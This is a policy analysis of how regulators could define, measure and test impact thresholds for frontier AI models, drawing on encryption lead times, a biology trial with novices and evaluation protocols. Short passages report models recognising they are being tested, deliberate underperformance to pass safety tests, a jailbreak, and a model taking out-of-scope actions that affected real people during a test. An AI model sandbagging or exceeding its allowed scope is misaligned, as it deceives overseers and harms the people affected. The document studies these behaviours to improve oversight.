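An impact threshold depends on what people's use of a model changes in the world. It is harder to define than a threshold on training computation or test scores, and proposals for new laws tend to postpone the definition. OpenAI's mid-2026 framework for regulating frontier AI is an example. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified the thresholds and methods of measurement far less fully than other parts of the plan, especially how federal law would override state law.

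### What a definition has to specify

A usable definition needs seven elements. The table gives one invented set of answers, for a threshold on help with making toxins.

| Element | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Field of research | Which work counts | Making any toxin on a published list |
| Actor | Whose abilities count | Teams of three recent biology graduates |
| Baseline | What the teams have without the model | Web search and the AI models of January 2025 |
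| Size of effect | How much help is too much | At least 15 percentage points more teams succeed |
| Period | How long the teams have, and how long the result stands | Six months' work; a new test after a year |
| Confidence | How sure officials must be | 90% |
| Consequence | What the developer must do | Limit toxin research to vetted customers |

H.R. 9477, for example, lacks at least a baseline and a size of effect.

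Changing one element of the threshold can change whether a model crosses it. Suppose 5% of the graduate teams succeed with the baseline tools and 25% with the model, while 80% of experienced teams succeed with either. The model crosses the threshold in the table, but it would not cross one defined for experienced teams.

The baseline affects whether the rule treats companies alike. Suppose two companies release equally capable models a month apart. If the baseline includes every tool already on the market, the earlier model raises the success rate by 20 points and the later one adds nothing. The regulator would then restrict one company while its rival could sell the same help to anyone. If the baseline includes only the tools available on a fixed date before both releases, the rule covers both models.

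A regulator can measure the size of the effect as a difference or a ratio. A rise from 5% to 25% is 20 percentage points, or a factor of 5. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is a factor of 10 but less than one point. A 15-point cut-off would miss the second rise, even though it could matter a great deal if thousands of groups tried.

The regulator also needs a default for unclear results. If an unclear result counts as safe, developers benefit from running small, imprecise tests. For the worst weapons, a law could instead require the developer to show that the model's effect is below the threshold, though some harmless models would then fail too.

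### Four changes a threshold could measure

A regulator could base an impact threshold on skill, cost, calendar time or lead time. The sample clauses below leave out some of the seven elements to stay short.

| What the model changes | Sample clause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | At least 15 percentage points more graduate teams complete a listed step towards a weapon | Misses experts who merely work faster |
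| Cost | A working attack on a listed type of system costs less than $75,000 | A price cut can cross the cut-off |
| Calendar time | A state laboratory finishes a listed weapon at least a year sooner | Ignores how long defenders need |
| Lead time | A listed attack becomes usable before defenders can protect the systems it threatens | Needs forecasts of both attack and defence |

Skill matters most for terrorism, because it determines how many people could carry out an attack. Suppose 1,000 people in the world can make a certain toxin, and one in 100,000 people with that ability would try each year. The expected number of attempts is one a century. If a model extends the ability to a million people who are equally inclined to try, the expected number rises to ten a year. Making the original 1,000 people twice as fast would raise it to two a century at most, though speed matters much more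 for a state laboratory.

A cost threshold would catch some of both dangers, but a developer could cross it by cutting prices, without changing its model. Anthropic's two cryptographic attacks cost about $100,000 each in model use. If the company halved its prices, similar work would cost about $50,000 and fall below the $75,000 in the sample clause. Applying the rule then wouldn't be wrong, because cheaper attacks are a real danger. But a test before release could not settle whether the model complied, because its price could change later. Another problem is that few outsiders know what a secret weapons programme costs.

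A calendar-time threshold can rank dangers in the wrong order. If AI cuts the development of a weapon from 20 years to 10, the acceleration is a factor of 2, but defenders who need two years to prepare still have plenty of time. If AI cuts the development of an attack from 12 months to 9, the acceleration is only a factor of 1.33, but defenders who need 10 months would no longer be ready in time.

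Lead time avoids that mistake because it accounts for the defenders. A regulator could first work out how much acceleration would leave defenders too little time, then test whether a model provides that much, so it would not have to measure lead time directly for every model. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar order for risk in general.

### How much acceleration is too much for encryption?

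Encryption is the easiest field for this calculation, because the people who look after it already use a rule named after the mathematician Michele Mosca. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years an organisation needs to replace its encryption, and z the years until someone can break the old encryption. The data are at risk if

x + y > z.

The secrecy and migration times are added together because the organisation keeps using the old encryption until the migration ends. Suppose its records must stay secret for 5 years, the migration takes 4, and an attack is 12 years away. The last record to use the old encryption dates from year 4 and must stay secret until year 9, which is 3 years before the attack.

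Mosca devised the rule for the threat from quantum computers, but it works for any cause of a break. If AI makes the whole effort to break the encryption *a* times as fast, the attack arrives after z/a years. The data become at risk when *a* exceeds the critical acceleration,

z/(x + y).

In the example, the critical acceleration is 12/9, or about 1.33. If AI also halves the organisation's migration time, the critical acceleration rises to 12/7, or about 1.71. The table shows results under other assumptions.

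| Case | Secrecy (x) | Migration (y) | Attack without AI (z) | Critical acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 years | 4 years | 12 years | 1.33 |
| AI halves migration time | 5 | 2 | 12 | 1.71 |
| Migration is instant | 5 | 0 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Login code that expires in a minute | About 0 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Diplomatic cable | 14 | 4 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Earlier attack | 5 | 4 | 8 | 0.89 |
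| Later attack | 5 | 4 | 20 | 2.22 |

A critical acceleration below 1 means that the data are at risk even without AI, as with the diplomatic cables, whose owner should start migrating immediately. The login codes would be in danger only if AI tripled the speed of the attack. A single cut-off for "encryption" would therefore be far too late for some data and needlessly strict for others.

Experts may also disagree about when the attack would arrive without AI. If one expects it in 8 years and another in 20, they will disagree about whether an acceleration of 2 is dangerous, even if they agree on the measurement. A regulator could instead set a cut-off for how much a model raises the probability of the attack. If experts put the chance of the attack arriving within nine years at 10% without the model and 25% with it, the regulator would compare that 15-point rise with the cut-off.

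Speeding up attackers and defenders equally favors attackers, because AI can't shorten the time that records must stay secret. In the original example, that time is 5 years, and the data become at risk once both sides work more than 1.6 times as fast. At exactly 1.6 times, the attack arrives after 7.5 years and the migration takes 2.5, which leaves just the 5 years required.

The critical acceleration applies to the whole attack, including steps that AI doesn't speed up. If 6 of the 12 years go into building hardware at the usual pace, the remaining research has to go twice as fast for the attack to arrive in year 9. A regulator who compared a research speed-up of 1.5 with the critical acceleration of 1.33 would raise a false alarm.

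Governments also need time to respond. If agreeing on a response and carrying it out takes a year, the warning should come when the attack is 10 years away, at an acceleration of 12/10, or 1.2. The margin also shrinks while the organisation delays its migration. If it hasn't begun after three years, the attack is 9 years away and migration still takes 9 years, so no margin is left even if AI has contributed nothing.

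Here is how a lead-time clause might read with all seven elements:

> A model crosses the threshold if the agency finds it more likely than not that a foreign intelligence service, using the model within two years of its release, would bring an attack on a listed cipher forward from the date in the agency's January 2026 forecast to a date before the cipher's cutoff. The cutoff is one year after the last data protected by the cipher stop being sensitive. If a model crosses the threshold, the agency must warn the owners of those data and may limit the model's use for research on the cipher.

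The clause is long, and a judge could still dispute the forecast. But the agency would have to publish, or at least record, its values for x, y and z, and a reviewer could see which of them the decision depended on. Outsiders had none of these values in the 2026 cryptography case.

### Does the same calculation work for software flaws and biology?

It works well for a software flaw that attackers and defenders learn about at the same time. There is usually no secrecy period to add, so the critical acceleration is the attackers' time divided by the defenders' time. In the earlier hospital example, that is 40 days divided by 30, again about 1.33. If the hospitals could install fixes in 15 days, the critical acceleration would rise to 2.67.

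If attackers find the flaw themselves, the defenders' 30 days don't start until someone notices the attack. The defenders then have no lead time, so no level of acceleration is low enough to be safe. For a model that finds unknown flaws, the regulator would do better to estimate the share of those flaws that software makers find and fix before attackers find them. The makers could raise that share by using a fast model.

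This calculation is harder to apply to biology. The defenders' time would be how long they need to develop, manufacture and distribute protection, and the attackers' time would be how long a group needs to make and release a pathogen. But nobody can make a vaccine for an unknown pathogen in advance, so defenders may start developing one only after the attack. The calculation is more useful for general defences, such as better ventilation and stocks of masks. If a country needs 6 years to put these in place and a group would need 15 years to become capable of an attack, the critical acceleration is 2.5.

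But a group without the necessary skill might never succeed unaided, in which case there would be no attackers' time to divide. A biological clause should therefore state a date or a number of years. In this example, the country would be in danger if the group became capable in less than 6 years.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned in August 2026 that some fields may be "offense-dominant", meaning that defenders can't develop or deploy protection in time. It cited research in which AI models designed working viral genomes and did much better than human virologists on questions about laboratory problems. These results are evidence of capability, but they don't show how many years a real group would need, which is the number a lead-time threshold depends on.

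### How strong should the evidence be?

The more harm a response does when it is mistaken, the stronger the evidence for it should usually be. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of responding if it hasn't, and B the net benefit of responding if it has. Responding is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that p must exceed

C/(B + C).

If an unnecessary report costs $100,000 in staff time and a useful one gives the government a warning worth $10 million, a report is worthwhile when it has at least about a 1% chance of being useful. If a mistaken shutdown costs customers $1 billion and a justified one prevents a net $2 billion of damage, the government should shut the model down only when there is at least a one-in-three chance that the shutdown is justified.

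A large enough disaster changes that conclusion. If the shutdown would prevent a net $99 billion of damage, a probability of 1% would again be enough to justify it. That may be right for a real danger, but an official could use the same reasoning to justify almost any shutdown by imagining a worse disaster. A law could guard against this by requiring evidence of a specific way the model would cause the harm, and by making the shutdown order expire quickly unless an independent reviewer agrees to extend it.

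The July version of the FRONTIER Act already had lighter conditions for reports than for emergency orders, which required a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, three of the bill's four definitions of a reportable "critical safety incident" didn't require any harm. Companies would have had 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in the earlier draft. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, which would make withholding a report expensive.

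Other proposals focus on severe cases. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. If the evidence were only moderately strong, a government with only that power would have to either order a shutdown or do nothing. The following scale is one way to provide intermediate responses.

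| Evidence | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| One credible sign, such as a surprising test result | Confidential report to the regulator | The regulator closes the inquiry |
| An independent team confirms the effect | Further tests, and early access for defenders | A new test finds the effect below the cut-off |
| Tests and forecasts agree that defenders will run out of time | Faster migration or patching, and vetted access to the risky function | Defenders finish |
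| Strong evidence of an imminent attack or loss of control | Temporary suspension of the model | After a few weeks, unless an independent reviewer extends it |

A government can use Mosca's inequality to compare the responses that help defenders with those that slow attackers. In the original example, an acceleration of 1.5 brings the attack forward to year 8, one year too soon. The government could try to reduce the acceleration to 1.33, or help the organisation migrate in 3 years instead of 4. Either would be just enough to close the gap, but the faster migration would also protect against a foreign model that the government can't restrict.

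### Moving resources away from AI research

A lead-time threshold is harder to define for AI research, because there is no single attack to forecast and no single group of defenders whose response time could be measured. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress examined their letter in August and thought that there was empirical support for the companies' progress towards automating AI research, but that it was much less certain how much this would accelerate research and how large the risks were.

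It also found "pacing" too vague to guide policy and proposed a conditional version. Officials would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them after careful analysis. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff out of that research. It could use them to spread the benefits of existing AI, for example by serving more customers or building new applications, or to make further automation safer, through research on the models or stronger defences in society.

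People who disagree about how much AI research will speed up might still agree on such a rule today. Those who doubt it will speed up much have little reason to object, since they expect the threshold never to matter, while those who expect an explosion get a commitment in advance. The Institute for Progress also stresses that paced research could still be much faster than today's, as long as jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos didn't happen every day.

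The proposal leaves open which research should count, including whether to judge it by its speed or by the capabilities it aims at. Companies could also relabel their work. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model a better research assistant.

Moving computing power from research to customers works better as a response to crossing a threshold for AI research than to crossing one for weapons. If a company's unreleased models are improving too quickly, using its computers to serve hospitals and manufacturers slows the improvement. But serving more customers could make matters worse when the danger is that an existing model helps people make toxins.

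By late November, politicians had begun to propose direct limits on the pace of AI development. A report commissioned by California's governor called for the state to have the power to "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that a state law could limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into research. Such a limit is fairly easy to audit, but it doesn't limit the speed of research if the company's total computing power keeps growing. Under a 40% limit, a company that uses 60 of its 100 units of computing power for research would have to drop to 40. If it doubled its total to 200 units, it could use 80 and still comply.

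At the federal level, a revised FRONTIER Act would add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. A discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, goes further by letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to model development. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider it the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development, and note that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months.

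A cap on growth would limit acceleration directly, so a regulator would need the kind of baseline and measurement that Anthropic and METR have struggled with. The cap would probably be easier to enforce by limiting inputs such as computing power, but it would then be a proxy for acceleration again.

### A hazard scale and a review agency

Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), calls for AI hazard levels modelled on the existing scales for nuclear facilities and germs, with required safeguards at each level. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

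The document is unsigned, but its language closely resembles a statement by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. Mills (2026) reports in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that Kelly compared AI to nuclear weapons in late November and demanded "independent examiners in these companies". The resemblance makes Kelly or his office a plausible source but does not establish who wrote the document.

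A common scale would improve on company policies, in which one firm's "critical" and another's "high" refer to different things. Each step up the scale would also bring stronger safeguards. But the nuclear scale rests largely on how much radioactive material a building holds, and a kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous next year as it is today. The danger from a model also depends on who can use it and how well others have prepared, which can change. The agencies would still have to decide what separates one level from the next, and the document doesn't make acceleration part of the scale. They could use lead time as the measure. A model might move up a level, for instance, when defenders' margin fell below three years, and again when it reached zero.

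The plan would also place federal examiners inside the companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants, with full access to facilities and models, including unreleased ones. The SAFE AI Act would similarly have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally. For AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, the unsigned framework adds independent testing and possible civil liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks.

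In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) is concerned with the institution that would make the decisions. Rasser starts from the June letter that took Anthropic's two models offline for 18 days. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found the jailbreak, and its chief executive passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary. The government acted within about a day, and it remains unclear whether any third party had checked the claim. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

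Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of every company's frontier models under the same process. The agency would have new emergency powers designed for AI, and its remedies would be proportionate to the problem. In a case like June's, it might first have had an independent team reproduce the jailbreak, then ordered the developer to block the affected function while repairing the safeguards.

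One objection is that the industry would capture such an agency, or that whoever held power would politicise it. Rasser replies that the existing arrangement is worse, because one company's unchecked claim about a rival's product led to a worldwide shutdown. This is a persuasive argument for a fixed procedure, but the agency would still need a definition of the danger. Without one, its officials could interpret "proportionate" as freely as the Commerce Department interpreted "unacceptable risk".

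### Would it be better to strengthen defences?

Some critics would rather harden society's defences and regulate dangerous materials and acts than restrict the models. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* made an influential case for this, arguing that most protection against misuse should come at the point where someone tries to do harm. A model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, but an email company can check the sender and the links.

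Unlike thresholds, defences also don't require anyone to measure how much AI sped up an attack. A hospital that installs security fixes within a day is safer from attackers whether they use American models, foreign models or no AI. Anyone who makes a toxin still needs ingredients and equipment, so a government can monitor sales of these without knowing how long the buyer's plan took. Good defences are also useful if AI never speeds up attacks as feared. A system that detects a new pathogen early would help in a natural outbreak too, which is one reason the Institute for Progress recommends more investment in both cyber and biological resilience alongside its thresholds.

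But Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that cost, distribution and a lack of organisational capacity can delay or prevent the adoption of defences that already exist. (Some of these researchers disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services.) Controls on materials do little about code-breaking, which needs no materials beyond computers. Laws against harmful acts deter only people whom the police can find, which excludes most foreign intelligence officers.

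Even a government that relied mainly on defences would have to decide which ones to build first. A duty to report dangerous results would help it decide, and would place little burden on anyone. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second among the field's priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

Mosca's inequality gives a rough guide to when to use stronger measures. If defenders can finish in time by spending more, as they could in the example at an acceleration of 1.5, a government has little reason to restrict a model that is useful for other things. At an acceleration above 2.4, even an instant migration would be too late for some records, because an adversary may already have copied them. A restriction might then be worthwhile, but only if the adversary couldn't get the same acceleration from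 its own model.

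## How could a regulator measure whether the threshold has been crossed?

The sample threshold for toxins depends on how many more graduate teams succeed with the model than with older tools. A randomised trial can measure that directly, but it takes months and needs hundreds of people. Benchmarks, trials with experts, usage records and company reports are quicker or cheaper, so a regulator could use them to decide which models need a full trial.

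### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

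The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and included irrelevant materials in the inventory. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

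The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks, which involved cells, DNA and a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The difference was largest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI could have affected who kept attending. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for multiple tests, and four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of at least one false positive.

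The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more members of the AI group succeeded. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

### No effect or no detected effect?

The main result doesn't show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance (the trial's statistical power) of detecting that gap. Far fewer people succeeded than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, even if AI had that effect.

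If the success rates are p₁ without the model and p₂ with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per group, more than five times as many as in this trial. If attendance were the same as in this trial, they would spend about 127,000 hours in the laboratory.

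A regulator can still learn from a small trial by looking at the range of effects compatible with the result. For the three central tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. In percentage points, the same counts give an interval from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. A regulator with a cut-off of 15 points could conclude that these models fell below it for these people and tasks, but a regulator whose cut-off was a doubling of the success rate could not tell whether the models had reached it.

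Showing that a model has crossed a cut-off is much harder than showing that it helps at all. Suppose a model raises the success rate of graduate teams from 5% to 25%. A regulator would need about 46 teams per group for an 80% chance of detecting any effect, but about 424 per group for an 80% chance of showing, with 90% confidence, that the effect exceeds 15 percentage points.

### Why the result says little about newer models

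Participants in the trial used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and did not have GPT-5 until August. These models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, which few people completed. A later model that avoided these mistakes could remove one of the main obstacles. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools already make fewer such mistakes. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do.

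A finding that models help little applies only to the models in the trial and weaker ones. A positive result would have stayed relevant for longer. If the models of 2025 had tripled the success rate, there would be little reason to expect stronger models to help less, unless their safeguards had improved.

### What benchmarks can screen for

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for AI models. Once experts have written one, testers can run it on a new model within days. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI developed it with the US government's AI testing centre. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got about 50% right; the best got roughly 67%. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train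 their models on them.

A regulator can't convert a benchmark score of 67% into a number of successful teams, because the score doesn't measure what a person does with the answers. The models in the laboratory trial had done well on biology benchmarks, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Beginners may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and a video can show them what healthy cells look like. Benchmarks are therefore best for identifying models that are clearly stronger than one a trial has already tested.

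### Trials with experts

For a state laboratory, the regulator needs to know how much time a model saves people who can already do the work. It could give specialists real but harmless problems and randomly choose which ones they solve with the model, as METR did with programmers. Each specialist would solve several problems, so the trial would need fewer people than one that counts successes among beginners.

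The test would still need many problems. If the time needed to solve similar problems typically varies by a factor of two, detecting an acceleration of 1.33 (the critical value in the encryption example) takes about 90 problems with the model and 90 without. If each problem takes a day without AI, ten specialists would each need up to 18 working days. The problems would also have to be new, because a model may have learned the answers to published ones.

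Such a trial can cover only short tasks, so it cannot show how a model affects a project lasting years. The specialists who agree to take part may also differ from those in a foreign weapons programme.

### Usage records and company reports

Companies already have records of what people ask their models, and can use AI to search those records. They could find a group working through the steps of making a toxin, which no test before release would find. But a company can't see what people do with a competitor's model or with a downloaded one, and searching private conversations intrudes on users' privacy.

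Heavy use doesn't show that a model helped. In the laboratory trial, participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

A search can also miss cases because it covers the wrong records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. After it began assembling material for METR, it found more relevant transcripts and a fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A regulator that relies on records should therefore help decide which ones the company searches.

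Company reports cost a regulator the least and can include results that nobody else has, such as those from tests of unreleased models. But the company chooses what to test and what to leave out of the report, so a regulator could at least require the same details that it would for a claim based on a randomised trial.

### Getting too little out of a model

A model's measured ability depends on how testers use it. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that further training, extra tools and better prompts can change a model's performance. A tester who asks one plain question may conclude that the model can't do something a skilled user could get it to do in an afternoon.

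Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours' training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. This may be acceptable in a trial about beginners, since real beginners also use AI badly, but someone planning an attack might practise for months. A regulator could add a third group, coached by an AI specialist, to find out how much of the model's help the uncoached participants with AI had missed.

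### Models that suspect a test

Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warned in December that AI systems were becoming harder to oversee. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

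A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a different measure, in which Anthropic looked inside the same model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of the transcripts in one audit, Anthropic's method connected those signs to a concrete choice by the model. But cheema found that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

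For a threshold on dangerous help, the worst case is a model that does badly on purpose. If a model could solve 60% of the problems but deliberately failed in half its runs, it would score 30% and might pass as safe. Testers can look for this by giving it the same problems with and without signs of a test, or by training it briefly on similar problems to see whether its score jumps more than so little training would explain. A trial with human participants may be harder to identify as a test, because their questions look more like ordinary use.

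### One success or success every time

Many benchmarks measure a model's best or average performance, which hides how often it fails at something it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, in 136 sets of four close variants. The researchers had selected questions that some models got wrong. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers counted a set only if the model answered all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%.

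If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their mistakes clustered in particular questions. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception. That could be a serious weakness when a beginner photographs a dish of cells and asks what went wrong. But people answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, so a regulator shouldn't treat an imperfect model as useless.

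A model's reliability matters less when the user can easily check its answers. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, while the chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. An attacker who can test each attempt on a copy of the target needs only one success, so a 10% chance per attempt gives a 99.5% chance of success over 50 attempts. A beginner who follows a 20-step procedure and can't spot mistakes needs every step to be right, so even 98% reliability per step gives only a 67% chance of success. A regulator should test for at least one success in many tries for software attacks, and for consistent success in work that beginners can't check.

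### Who could run the tests

The obvious American candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST also launched a programme in July to grade models on data their developers haven't seen.

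But the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that a White House office asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Developers and the public would have less reason to trust a verdict if they suspected political officials had influenced it.

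The NSA can handle secrets and already has its classified cyber benchmark, but it would need other agencies' help to run a trial on toxins. The UK institute, AISI, has broader experience. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. AISI can't impose an American threshold, but its results could serve as an independent check.

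Testers need more access than an ordinary customer account provides. They need a version of the model without safeguards to measure what it could do if someone defeated them, and they may need to train it further to draw out its full ability. The UK institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which is no longer its standard practice in such tests.

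Outside evaluators such as METR can add expertise and independence, but they depend on companies for access. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice asks developers of models that could pose systemic risks to let external evaluators test those models for free. By September, major AI companies had committed to giving outsiders access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). A regulator would still have to specify which model version evaluators get, for how long, and whether the company can stop them from publishing.

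### What the Federation of American Scientists recommends

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes separating the people who test a model from those who set the threshold, since the NSA is involved in both under the June order. It would give the testing to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't take money from the developers they would assess.

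These centres would report that a model exceeds the threshold, doesn't exceed it or is "undetermined", and the NSA's director would still make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million for each year after that, with roughly 15–30 evaluations a year at the start. It doubts that CAISI has the staff to do this work within the order's 30 days.

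Under the memo's proposal, less of the evidence would be public. Each report would include the methods, results and limitations, but would stay classified. The public would see only the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to powerful models, and could comment on a draft of those criteria first. Outsiders could judge whether a company qualified for early access, but not whether a model had crossed the threshold.

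The Federation of American Scientists' memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, so companies could no longer pick a lenient auditor. Industry fees would pay for the system.

A regulator could safely publish more than the first memo suggests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, sharing more information can increase trust and help other researchers repeat a study, though disclosure involves complex trade-offs. Hong and colleagues published their success rates, statistical plan and analysis code after an advisory board that included biosecurity experts approved publication. For a classified test, the regulator could publish the number of teams, success rates, uncertainty and verdict without revealing the tasks.

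### A sample protocol

The following hypothetical protocol applies to the sample toxin threshold, which has a cut-off of 15 percentage points. All the tests use harmless substitutes for toxins.

| Stage | Time | What the testers do | When the model goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 2 weeks | Run a private benchmark many times, with tools and without safeguards | It clearly beats every model that a trial has cleared |
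| Expert review | 6 weeks | Have specialists draw out its best help and look for deliberate failure | It could get beginners past a step that stopped most teams in earlier trials |
| Randomised trial | 6 months | Compare 100 teams that have the model with 100 that don't | It gets a verdict |
| Monitoring | After release | Check usage records and company reports | Signs of dangerous help lead to a new review |

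Screening should flag doubtful cases, because a false alarm leads only to six weeks of expert review. Suppose 5 of 100 models would cross the threshold, and screening flags all 5 along with 19 harmless ones. A flagged model then has only about a one-in-five chance of being over the threshold, which is far too low to justify a lasting restriction. If the experts clear 15 of the 19 harmless models, the regulator needs to run nine trials instead of 100. It should also occasionally run a trial on an unflagged model, to learn how many dangerous ones screening misses.

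Each trial employs 600 people, in teams of three, for half a year. At an annual salary of $60,000, their pay alone comes to $18 million. Even a trial of that size can't always show whether the threshold has been crossed. The table assumes that 5% of teams succeed without the model. The regulator can be 90% confident that the true effect is above the lower limit, and 90% confident that it is below the upper one.

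| Teams that succeed with the model | Measured effect | Lower and upper limits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 0.2 and 9.8 | Below the threshold |
| 15% | 10 points | 4.6 and 15.4 | Undetermined |
| 25% | 20 points | 13.8 and 26.2 | Undetermined |
| 30% | 25 points | 18.5 and 31.5 | Above the threshold |

During a trial, the developer could release the model but limit its help with toxin research to vetted customers. If the verdict is undetermined, that limit could continue for up to six months while the regulator adds more teams. If the verdict is still undetermined after that, the law's default rule would apply.

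## What happens to the test when general-purpose AI keeps changing?

The trial for the sample toxin threshold takes about eight months from the start of screening to a verdict. If testers had begun on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, they would finish in February 2027. Anthropic has since upgraded both twice, on 1 September and 9 November, so the verdict would be about a model two upgrades out of date.

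Faster testing would help but wouldn't be enough, because prices, tools, safeguards and rival models change too, and a change in any of them can make an accurate result obsolete.

### The same work gets cheaper

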